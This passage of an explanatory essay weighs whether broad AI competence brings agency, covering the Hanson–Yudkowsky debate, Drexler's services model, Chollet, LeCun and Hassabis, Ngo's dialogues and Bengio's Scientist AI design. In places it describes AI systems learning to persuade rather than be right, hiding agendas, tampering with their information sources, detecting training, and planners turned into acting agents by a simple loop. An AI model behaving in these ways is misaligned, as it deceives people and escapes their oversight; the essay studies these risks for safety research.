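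Hanson has since added evidence from the history of innovation. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a summary by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, he notes that most innovation consists of many little things, with an occasional bigger one. Measured by citations per paper, progress isn't "lumpy" in any academic field. The summary also reports his view that intelligence is a collection of many tools, none of them fully general. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a 2022 passage in which he doubts that there is a "lumpy conceptual essence" to being better.

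However, progress could be smooth even if narrow competence is close to general competence. A thousand small improvements to a shared ability, such as forming hypotheses, would each make a system slightly better at both engineering and psychology. The citation record shows how big improvements are, but not how many subjects each one affects.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people overrate knowledge because they can see it. They know what they have learned about gravity, but they can't observe the brain circuitry that let them learn it. He wrote that you have to look at a chimpanzee to see that circuitry vary. He thought programmers who typed in knowledge without the underlying algorithms would get only "a tape recorder playing back human words".

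In the Cyc project, Douglas Lenat's team enters facts about the world by hand in logical form. Hanson thought Cyc was promising and shared Lenat's view that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless code and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play exactly as before, but he expected the test to show that Cyc knew nothing about the real world.

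*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in the debate, sides with Yudkowsky on this point. Cyc has grown to about 25 million logical statements, but modern AI has not needed them. The review sides with Hanson on the importance of computing power, because Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson had predicted that superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", which fairly describes how developers later built language models.

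### GPT-3 and the 2008 positions

In 2021, Yudkowsky claimed that GPT-3 had generalised more widely than either side of his debate with Hanson had expected. Whether he was right depends on what each of them said in 2008. As Yudkowsky recalled to Ngo, Hanson had thought that developers would need to train AI on many separate domains that did not generalise to each other, while Yudkowsky had argued that complex designs would generalise across subjects.

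*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the published debate did not find Yudkowsky's argument that the brain has no "Car Design Cortex", so his own recollection is the only evidence that he used it against Hanson at the time. He did make a related prediction that it would be hard to get humanlike performance at a job such as biology research without a mind that could learn many other jobs. He compared expecting otherwise to expecting a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. This prediction is about how many jobs such a mind could learn, and it doesn't address how simple the mind's design would be.

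Hanson had combined two ideas, and GPT-3 fit the first much better than the second. The first is that a capable system needs a great deal of content, which developers give language models by training them on an enormous amount of human writing. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for the work on data, more than for the architecture. The second is that people have to build many particular tools. OpenAI trained a single network to predict text, and it learned some grammar and some arithmetic without OpenAI writing a module for either. The network may still contain many separate tools, but nobody had to design them.

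How much human content a system needs also depends on the task. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters less than Hanson thought. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, since his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and far more kinds of object than Go, started by learning from human games.

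In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson granted that recent systems with relatively simple designs had achieved "impressive performance on an impressively wide range of tasks". But he saw no reason to think foom more likely, because the systems had done almost nothing to improve themselves and the best was not much better than the second or third best. He restated his position in *AI Risk Again* in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that people who fear foom have to suppose that one small venture might stumble on a single extremely potent innovation, whereas ventures and innovations have always been small compared with the world economy.

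Hanson concedes ground on how broad AI competence is but defends his view of how fast it will advance. Even if he is right that no single company will suddenly leap ahead, the same model could still be both the best engineer and the best psychologist. His remark about self-improvement described the systems of 2022, so later systems could overturn it more easily than the rest of his case.

### General capability from bounded services

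*Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. The services are comprehensive because together they can cover the tasks people want done, including developing new services. The collection can therefore be general even if no single service is. This argument doesn't depend on intelligence itself being made up of specialised tools.

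Yudkowsky compared a mind to an economy because making any one product, such as a toaster, depends on a great deal of shared work. But in a real economy, no single factory makes toasters, dishwashers and light bulbs and also mines the copper. Drexler's model likewise relies on shared work but divides it among many AI systems.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a water company wants to find leaking pipes from sound recordings, and no existing service can do it. The job might go like this:

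1. An interface service questions the company's engineers and writes a specification. It says what recordings are available, how many false alarms the company can tolerate, and how much it will pay.
2. A matching service compares the specification with existing services. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a common space, so that a task lies near the services that might help with it. The matching service finds one that removes traffic noise and another that reads pipe maps, but none that recognises a leak.
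3. A planning service divides the job into those three parts, and the engineers approve the plan.
4. A development service fills the gap. It gathers recordings of known leaks and trains several candidate models, perhaps starting from one that already recognises other sounds. A separate testing service tries the candidates on recordings that it kept out of the training data.
5. The company puts the best candidate to work. Other companies can now use the leak detector, and a developer who wants to find faults in gas pipes can start from it.

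Drexler thinks that common definitions of superintelligence confuse the ability to learn with competence at a task. Humans use the same brain for both, but in software one process can train a system and another can use it. A leak detector, for example, doesn't have to know how to build another leak detector. AI research can also speed up by dividing the work among separate systems. Some services could design chips while others write training code or look for errors, and together they would help people build better services. The technology would then, in a sense, improve itself without any one system rewriting its own code.

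Drexler has kept to this general view as language models have become broader. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved to survive, and are a poor guide to systems trained to perform tasks.

A bounded service can still have broad abilities, though. Drexler accepts that a service may need broad knowledge of the world to do its job well, and a developer today could make a translation service by instructing a general language model to translate. That service would still have the model's other abilities, so limiting its job to translation would not keep it ignorant of how to manipulate people.

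### Who divides up the work?

The best reply to Drexler is that the third step, where the planning service divides the job, is hard when no one yet knows what the job involves. Leak detection is easy to divide because engineers already know roughly what it requires. Someone who sets out to cure a poorly understood disease can't list the necessary services at the start. They have to guess at the cause, choose an experiment that could prove the guess wrong, and notice when the result makes much of the plan pointless. Yudkowsky thinks many hard tasks share these subproblems. A service that could solve them for any task would be a general planner, and the other services would be its tools.

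The difficulty grows when the parts affect each other. A project with k parts has k(k − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is 10 pairs for 5 parts and 4,950 for 100. Specialists can work alone and hand over their results if most pairs don't interact, but if many do, the coordinator has to understand each part well enough to see how changing it will affect the others.

Drexler accepts some of this. He expects broadly capable systems to coordinate narrower ones, much as managers coordinate specialists in a company. But he thinks coordination can itself be a bounded service. Several planners could propose ways to do the job, other services could look for flaws, and people could choose among the proposals. No planner would have to keep pursuing the result after submitting its plan.

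That answer is about how the planner uses its ability, which remains just as general. People could divide up the work themselves, often well when it is familiar, but on a hard scientific problem their speed of thought and understanding would then limit the whole system. Drexler's model therefore gives good reason to expect specialised components where people already know how to break up a task, but it seems to move general competence into the planner where they don't.

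### Chollet's measure of generality

Chollet starts from a complaint about how researchers measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that a developer can buy skill at almost any fixed task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system unlimited practice. A high score at chess then shows little about how well the system would learn anything else. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks. Without its weights and averages, his formula for one task is:

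efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets while learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems with priors of 5 reach the same skill at a card game of difficulty 10. One needs 15 units of experience, so its efficiency is 10/(5 + 15), or 0.5. The other needs 95 units, so its efficiency is 10/(5 + 95), or 0.1, a fifth of the first system's.

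The formula gives a single score only after someone has chosen which tasks to average over. Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, based on how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. Some systems cope only with new examples of a familiar task. Others handle a broad category of related tasks, including situations their developers did not foresee. Humans can also take on new tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before. Even so, Chollet says human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

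In one of his examples, people who are asked for the shortest tour that visits every dot on a page quickly find one close to the best possible. When asked for the longest tour, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited dot. The two requests differ by one word, but humans have had much more reason to get good at finding short routes than long ones.

This shows that human ability has limits, but not that engineering and psychology are far apart. Humans learn both, so both are well within those limits.

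### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun called general intelligence an illusion on a podcast in December 2025, and gave chess as an example of the limits of human ability. The Decoder reported that he said people "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, such a system could learn anything computable. He was also impressed that humans had invented chess, science and 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

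Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, develop his side of the dispute in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They think comparing brains to Turing machines misses the point, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention.

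Hassabis's critics are right that what a Turing machine could compute in principle can't distinguish a general mind from a narrow one. An ordinary laptop with enough memory would also count as general in Hassabis's sense, even if its only program played tic-tac-toe. But Carlsen's weakness against computers is no better as evidence, because it concerns how well humans play chess, not how many things they can learn. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more relevant, because it concerns an ability that people used far outside the conditions in which it evolved.

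At Davos in January 2026, both men said that current language models fall short of human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). They disagree more about what comes next. At Google's developer conference later that year, Hassabis said human-level AI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

LeCun has also used a counting argument to argue that human intelligence is specialised. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 patterns, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting those patterns into two groups. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these ways of sorting. LeCun adds that if someone shuffled the fibres, the signal would contain as much information as before, but the brain would have great trouble learning to see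 with it. The visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result underlies this argument. David Wolpert first proved a version for learning, and in 1997 he and William Macready published a well-known version for search and optimisation. In the learning version, if every possible function from inputs to outputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs they have not seen.

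The smallest case has two inputs, A and B, each with an output of 0 or 1, which makes four possible functions. A learner sees the output for A and has to guess the output for B. The only fixed rules it can follow are to repeat A's output, reverse it, always guess 0 or always guess 1.

| Output for A | Output for B | Repeat A | Reverse A | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
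| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule is right for exactly two of the four functions. If the learner sees that A's output is 0, two functions fit, and they give different outputs for B, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true if A's output is 1. The learner is therefore right half the time overall, however clever the rule. Guessing at random doesn't help, because making one answer more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount.

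Adding more inputs changes nothing. For any unseen input, half of the functions that fit the data give 0 and half give 1.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that an AI that learns literally everything well is not feasible. They are right, since a learner can beat chance only by making assumptions that suit some problems and not others. But the theorem gives every function equal weight, and in real problems some functions are more common than others. Suppose that in 90 per cent of real problems A and B have the same output, with 0 and 1 equally common. The rule that repeats A is then right 90 per cent of the time, the rule that reverses A 10 per cent, and the two rules that ignore A 50 per cent. One rule is now better than the others, even though the four functions haven't changed.

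Most of the functions in the theorem are also unlike anything a person would want to learn. With 20 binary inputs there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 input patterns, so it takes 1,048,576 bits to list a function's outputs in full. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 functions can have a description shorter than a million bits, which is less than one in 2^48,576 of the total. Nearly all the rest have hardly any pattern to find. A mind could therefore learn every function that has a reasonably short rule and still learn only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all functions, which is how Goldfeder and colleagues describe the human mind.

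If real tasks behaved as the theorem assumes, learning one thing would never help with another. Driving blue cars would teach a system nothing about driving red ones, and training on English text would not reduce the amount of Python data a model needs, yet Hernandez and colleagues measured a huge reduction. The theorem treats every pair of tasks alike, so we can't use it to work out whether engineering is closer to psychology than to poetry. That depends on which regularities the subjects share, such as causes coming before effects, and on whether a learner can use the same assumptions for both.

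### Specialists on a limited budget

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument. A system with finite energy has less for each task as it takes on more, so one that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them.

This assumes that the tasks share no work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of training to spend on 100 tasks. If every task needs separate training, each gets 10 units. But suppose 600 units go on learning that is useful for all of them. Each task then benefits from those 600 units and gets 4 more of its own, a total of 604. With n tasks the total is:

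training that helps each task = 600 + 400/n

As n grows, this approaches 600 instead of zero. A specialist that uses all 1,000 units on one task still has an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on how much work the tasks share, which is the point in dispute.

Tasks can also interfere with each other. Goldfeder and colleagues point to negative transfer, in which tasks compete for capacity in a network or pull its training in conflicting directions, and they compare it with the trade-offs that lead animals to specialise. They conclude that a system that folds both proteins and laundry probably won't fold proteins as well as a specialist does, unless it develops specialised parts. That exception matters a great deal for safety, because a system that sends engineering questions to one part of its network and questions about people to another still has both abilities.

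Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is broader than their title suggests. They want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They expect it to need specialised modules and an internal model of the world, and they would measure progress by how quickly it learns new tasks. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun likewise describes today's protein models as specialised but hopes for more generic ones.

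If general intelligence means the ability to learn a very wide range of subjects, LeCun's adaptable system would have it. He and Hassabis would then disagree mostly about what to call such a system and how to build it. Neither proposes an AI that would stay narrow, and an AI that adapts faster can move more easily from one task to another.

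## The case that understanding can be had without agency

An AI could become good at a very wide range of subjects and still have no goals in the world. Someone who expects this can accept most of what Yudkowsky says about shared subproblems. Training in engineering might bring a system close to competence in chemistry, and even in psychology, without bringing it close to being an agent. Ngo defended this middle view in the 2021 dialogues, and a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is now trying to build a system based on it.

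### Oracles and tools

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways to control a question-answering AI, or Oracle. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal the same year, arguing that Yudkowsky's institute had paid too little attention to AI that works as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can begin with the same calculation, which finds the action that would score best on some measure. The agent then performs that action, while the tool shows it to people, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

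Yudkowsky replied that route finding makes this look too easy. Drivers mostly want to arrive quickly, and they can tell at a glance whether a route is sensible. A plan for curing a disease would have far more consequences than anyone could read through, so the tool would have to pick out the ones that matter. Its designers would then have to get a machine to recognise what people care about, which is part of what makes agents hard to build safely.

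Karnofsky's distinction concerns what happens after the calculation. Ngo argues that the calculation could itself lack much of what makes a mind an agent.

### Agency as a bundle of traits

By agency Ngo roughly means having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them over long periods. He divides it into six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
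- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the results they would lead to.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: its parts all work towards the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around traffic jams, but it has very little of the other traits. A physics model trained only on third-person data might have an excellent picture of the world that left itself out. An Oracle could work without planning, or without consequentialism. At the other extreme, Ngo said that running a company takes coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. He thought mathematics relied much more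 on recognising patterns.

Ngo attributed the combination of understanding and agency in humans to how they evolved. Their ancestors had to keep their bodies alive in a harsh environment, and they lived in groups that rewarded people who gained power. Emotions and other deeply ingrained reward signals still drive much of what people pursue. Without these signals, he suggested, people would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Evolution hardly selected for skill at science. Ngo concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

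He finds some support in Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills that seem hard to people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If the pattern holds, research could be easier to automate than something as deeply rooted in people as having desires. He also cites the human visual system, which does sophisticated work without having aims of its own.

Training on questions or mathematics rewards few of the traits that make up agency. A system that answers each question separately gains nothing from remembering last month, and it can usually answer correctly without a picture of itself. Ngo imagined a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the data, but it would lose track of what it was doing if left running for a month.

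Ngo also describes how understanding could grow without agency. To memorise more and more patterns, a network has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the network gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so their success is weaker evidence for his account than if he had predicted it.

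Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of Ngo's case, questioned the comparison with evolution. She found it plausible that predicting the world has much more in common with influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science. If so, human abilities have already carried over between tasks less alike than the two Ngo hopes to keep apart.

Ngo also gave reasons why AIs might acquire the bundle after all. Training in rich simulated worlds would reward systems that plan far ahead. A mind's goals can also extend beyond the setting in which it learned them. Some people, for example, work for results centuries from now, although evolution never selected anyone for doing so. His argument is therefore about what developers could build if they chose their training carefully, and many have chosen differently. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Superintelligent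 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that by early 2025 the leading AI companies were focusing on systems that plan, act and pursue goals across almost every task people do.

### Where Ngo and Yudkowsky agree

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree less about extremely capable systems than their debate suggests. In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo accepted that there is something fundamentally dangerous about intelligence. Any general intelligence must be able to break a distant goal into smaller ones and work through them. Developers want a system to apply this ability to everything except people, whom it must not treat as means to an end. Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that this exception becomes more unnatural as the ability grows.

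He doubted that the same holds for systems that are only somewhat better than humans. He hoped that AIs would surpass people at mathematics or economics, which humans did not evolve to do, before they surpassed people at gaining power. People might then have time to use superhuman research, including research on AI safety, before the most dangerous abilities arrived.

Yudkowsky partly agreed with Ngo. He usually treats the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein as small, but he called this one of the rare cases where it matters. He said that an AI at the village idiot's level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world if Ngo was right about what was happening inside it. He was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level.

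Ngo told Filan that he expected AIs to master tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or perhaps a day before they could manage strategically vital ones lasting six months or a year. But he also expected each tenfold increase in length to be about as hard as the one before. Six months is about 180 times as long as a day, and a day is 288 times as long as five minutes. On that assumption, a system that has gone from five-minute tasks to day-long ones is already more than halfway to six-month ones. The period in which weak coherence over time protects people would then be brief, particularly if developers were trying to improve coherence.

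### Why science is harder to keep safe than theorem proving

Ngo and Yudkowsky began with theorem proving because it seemed the clearest case. Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematicians pursue goals constantly, since they prove small theorems on the way to larger ones. But he thought that if a machine relied on memorised patterns and deep search, its search program might be powerful enough to prove theorems without being able to reflect on itself.

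He gave three reasons why science is harder to keep safe: people have to judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it often has to plan experiments, which means choosing actions by their results.

Human judgement matters for safety because a system that people reward for convincing them may learn to be convincing instead of right, even if it has no ambitious goals.

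Ngo replied that hypotheses involve modelling the real world to varying degrees. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and results from a particle collider are very different from what a body sees and hears. An AI that learned from data more like the collider results might solve scientific problems without knowing that it was an AI or was being trained.

Yudkowsky separated two questions. The first is whether an AI has to model itself to do science. The second is whether an AI that does science would be so close to modelling itself that it could start by accident, especially if this helped even slightly with its task. Similarly, a system that only ever has to drive red cars could also drive a blue one. Ngo thought an AI was unlikely to start modelling itself by accident. Nearly every organism has some model of itself, but he argued that this is only because selection strongly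 favoured it.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about experiments in a similar way. Ngo said that a scientist needs to affect the world much less than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky answered that how much a system affects the world matters less than the machinery it needs to do so at all. If you asked people in the sixteenth century for a single mRNA vaccine, they would have to invent nearly everything they would need to make millions. Ngo replied that a system might understand only shallowly how actions lead to results, as Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 understood language.

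They roughly agreed that a system with shallow understanding will fail on problems slightly outside its training data. But good research consists largely of problems slightly outside what anyone has seen. A system that failed this test would be easier to trust but less useful as a scientist, and one that passed would have the deeper ability that worried Yudkowsky.

An intermediate case is an AI that analyses only data it had no part in producing, such as records from a collider that it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky accepted that this was probably less dangerous than active science, because the task doesn't require choosing actions in the world, though more dangerous than mathematics. He warned that training might still produce an active scientist if that were a simple way to get the right answers. He also saw no way of using such a system that would prevent the disasters he feared.

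How much science an AI could do from an archive alone depends on the field. Astronomers have learned what stars are made of and how they age without experimenting on them, but they choose where to point their telescopes, which such an AI couldn't do. In drug development, the important question is often what a new molecule does in a living body, so the AI would soon need data that the archive doesn't contain.

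### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues want an AI that covers all of science, including the choice of experiments, without becoming an agent. They hold that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Each comes in degrees, and they argue that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, can't do much harm however intelligent they are. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but restricts the system to reporting probabilities and tries to eliminate its goals.

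A system has a goal, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that estimates the probability of each category without favoring any has no such preference, but one that gives twice as much weight to one category does. A language model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed either, but later training usually makes it goal-directed, and a user can give it goals in a prompt.

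Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories about what causes what, in the form of logical statements, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The world model should favour theories that are short and fit the data:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L) · P(D | T)

T is a theory, D is the data, and L is the theory's length in bits. P(D | T) is how probable the theory makes the data. The inference machine then gives the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over all the theories:

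P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

Suppose only two theories explain why a drug works. Theory A is 3 bits shorter, which makes it 2^3 = 8 times as likely as theory B before considering the data, but the data are 4 times as probable under B. Theory A therefore ends up twice as likely as B, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the chance of liver damage is 10 per cent under A and 70 per cent under B, the overall chance is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 70, or 30 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 10 per cent, and might approve a drug that needs more tests.

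Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum over them. Bengio and colleagues would train it partly on examples generated by the world model. They compare this with Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman partly by training on games generated from the rules.

The system also has to learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals or pretenses. The design therefore treats a sentence in a book as evidence that someone wrote it. It treats the sentence's truth as a separate question, and the writer's motives as one possible explanation for why they wrote it.

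### Experiments without an experimenter

Yudkowsky's third reason was that experiments require planning. In Scientist AI, a separate network proposes experiments and people carry them out. The network favours experiments that are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. The standard measure is the expected information gain:

gain = H(outcome) − average H(outcome | theory)

H is uncertainty in bits. For a test with two possible outcomes, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For example, two theories might be equally likely to be true. If a positive result has a 90 per cent chance under one and a 10 per cent chance under the other, the test provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. If the chances are 60 and 50 per cent, it provides about 0.007 bits, roughly one-seventieth as much.

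Bengio and colleagues would simulate the research to train this network with fewer resources. The system would pick a possible experiment, draw a relevant theory from the world model, and draw an outcome that the theory predicts. After many repetitions, a second network could estimate how informative a new experiment would be without simulating it many times.

This is still a search for actions with particular results, as Yudkowsky said it would have to be. But the only result that counts is what the experiment would reveal, and the system doesn't perform it. His objection would apply if the machinery for this search could easily be used for other ends. Bengio and colleagues recognise a related danger, that the system might find ways to tamper with the source of its information. They would rule out such experiments and have another copy of Scientist AI check the rest for harm.

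### Why no goals should arise

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect that training Scientist AI wouldn't give it goals. The simplest is that its answers are never rewarded for their effects. A reinforcement learning agent can get more reward by changing its surroundings, but Scientist AI can improve its score only by changing its own parameters to better explain a fixed set of data.

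Each question also has only one right answer, given the data and the preference for short theories. A system that always gave that answer would have no freedom to choose answers for their effects. Questions with impossible premises are an exception, because the calculation becomes zero divided by zero and any answer is allowed, so the system should refuse them. A larger problem is that a real network only approximates the right answer. Random errors would make it less useful without making it manipulative, but its errors might consistently push people in one direction.

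Some predictions make themselves true. If an AI that everyone trusts predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money where it is. Either prediction would be correct, so the AI would in effect be choosing the outcome. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That removes the choice, but it answers a slightly different question from the one the customers care about.

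The system would keep no memory from one question to the next, so it would have nowhere to store a long-term aim. A theory with a hidden agenda would also have to be longer, and ten extra bits make a theory 2^10 = 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered. The agenda would also tend to make the theory's predictions worse, or use computing power that the network needs for predicting.

The length argument works well against an agenda that doesn't help explain the data. It is weaker against planning machinery that does, because a ten-bit penalty is cancelled if the longer theory makes the data 1,024 times more probable. A good model of the world has to predict what the agents in it do. Bengio and colleagues argue that a scientist can model agents without being one. Yudkowsky had said, about proposals to rely on text prediction, that predicting deep reasoning about goals requires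 the same general abilities as doing that reasoning.

To predict a grandmaster's moves reliably, a system has to be able to find good moves, but it doesn't have to want to win. Similarly, a Scientist AI that could predict skilled manipulators would know a great deal about manipulation. Its safety would come from having no goals that this knowledge could serve and no means of acting on it, not from scientific skill being very different from skill at manipulation.

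### Progress by 2026

Bengio now leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is developing the system. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case. The central property is consequence invariance, which means training gives the system no feedback about what its answers cause. According to the safety case, under stated conditions, training such a system is extremely unlikely to make it dangerous. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Nothing in training encourages this, and the training objective penalises the inaccurate probabilities it would require.

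This answers the worry about errors that lean in one direction, as long as the conditions hold in a real network. LawZero proposes experiments to test whether they do. It says the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that developers build on top of it. LawZero is working on such agents itself.

LawZero reports a study by its researchers that bears on how easily a system might come to model itself. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some of the disturbances resembled ones that developers use in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be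 able to detect that it is in training. This counts a little against Ngo's view that self-modelling is hard to reach by accident. But noticing a disturbance is only a small part of having a model of oneself, and the study tested language models, whereas the long-term plan for Scientist AI is to train it from scratch in a different way.

The largest technical uncertainty is whether the design works at scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods of generating theories only in particular subjects, and only with theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

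A more agentic approach to automated science is further along. The confusingly named AI Scientist, which researchers at Sakana AI and elsewhere described in *Nature* in March 2026, does everything from choosing an idea to writing the paper. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one of the system's manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. A single workshop paper is a modest achievement, and it doesn't show that research needs an agent. But it suggests that developers who want automated research can build an autonomous system sooner than one Bengio would consider safe.

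## Is a system that only answers or plans one step from one that acts?

Scientist AI would report probabilities and leave people to choose what to do. A plan generator writes out a whole course of action, such as a way to make a vaccine for a new virus, and leaves people only to approve it and carry it out. How much safer this is than an agent that also acts depends on how much of the agent's dangerous ability lies in making the plan and how much in carrying it out.

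### The hypothetical planner

In the 2021 dialogues, Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, does impressive work without choosing what to recognise based on the results. He asked why a planning system couldn't choose its plans in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path to an outcome, and the only way to find good plans is to favour the ones that lead to that outcome. He calls this consequentialism and thinks planning requires it, whatever kind of system does the planning.

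The calculation he had in mind looks roughly like this:

best plan = the p that maximises Σ P(o | p, s) · V(o)

Here s is the situation, o is a possible outcome, P(o | p, s) is the chance that plan p leads to that outcome, and V(o) is the value the planner gives it. Suppose one plan has a 60 per cent chance of producing a vaccine worth 100 points, and another has a 90 per cent chance of producing a weaker vaccine worth 50. Multiplying chance by value gives the first plan a score of 60 and the second 45, so the planner writes down the first. As in Karnofsky's comparison of tools and agents, an agent could make the same calculation and then carry out the plan.

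Ngo then imagined a system that takes any goal and any situation, even a hypothetical one, and writes a plan that would achieve the goal there. In his view, this system reasons about consequences but isn't a consequentialist, because it doesn't use its own outputs as a means to anything. An agent applies the same skill to its own situation.

Yudkowsky accepted that this idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous than an agent, though still dangerous. But if someone described the real world as the "hypothetical" situation, the system would produce powerful plans for the real world without any change to the system itself. He also worried that training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system whose goals are limited to those problems, just as natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes but didn't produce people who care only about that.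 And he worried that a plan that would harm its readers in an imagined situation might also harm the people who read it in the real one.

Soares pointed out that many readers would still see a difference between a planner, which describes a plan, and an agent, which executes it. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real, but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing, meaning that someone could connect its output to a system that carries out instructions.

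### What the outer command has to do

One command is enough only if the plan is a complete list of instructions that a machine can follow, and few ambitious plans can be. If a research project has 20 experiments with two possible results each, a plan that covers every case has 2^20, or about a million, endings. It is far easier to plan a little, see what happens and plan again:

1. Describe the present situation to the planner.
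2. Ask it for a plan.
3. Carry out the first step.
4. Return to step 1.

This loop takes only a few lines of code and turns a planner into an agent. Soares made a related point in his notes on the dialogue. He wrote that people should imagine a system that replans as events unfold, and that a loop in which an AI and people replan together still has the property that worried Yudkowsky, to the extent that the loop works.

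But the loop works only if something describes the situation accurately, the steps are specific enough for a machine to carry out, and the planner detects its mistakes before they pile up. A step such as "negotiate a lower price with the supplier" is too vague, because it leaves the hardest part to a person.

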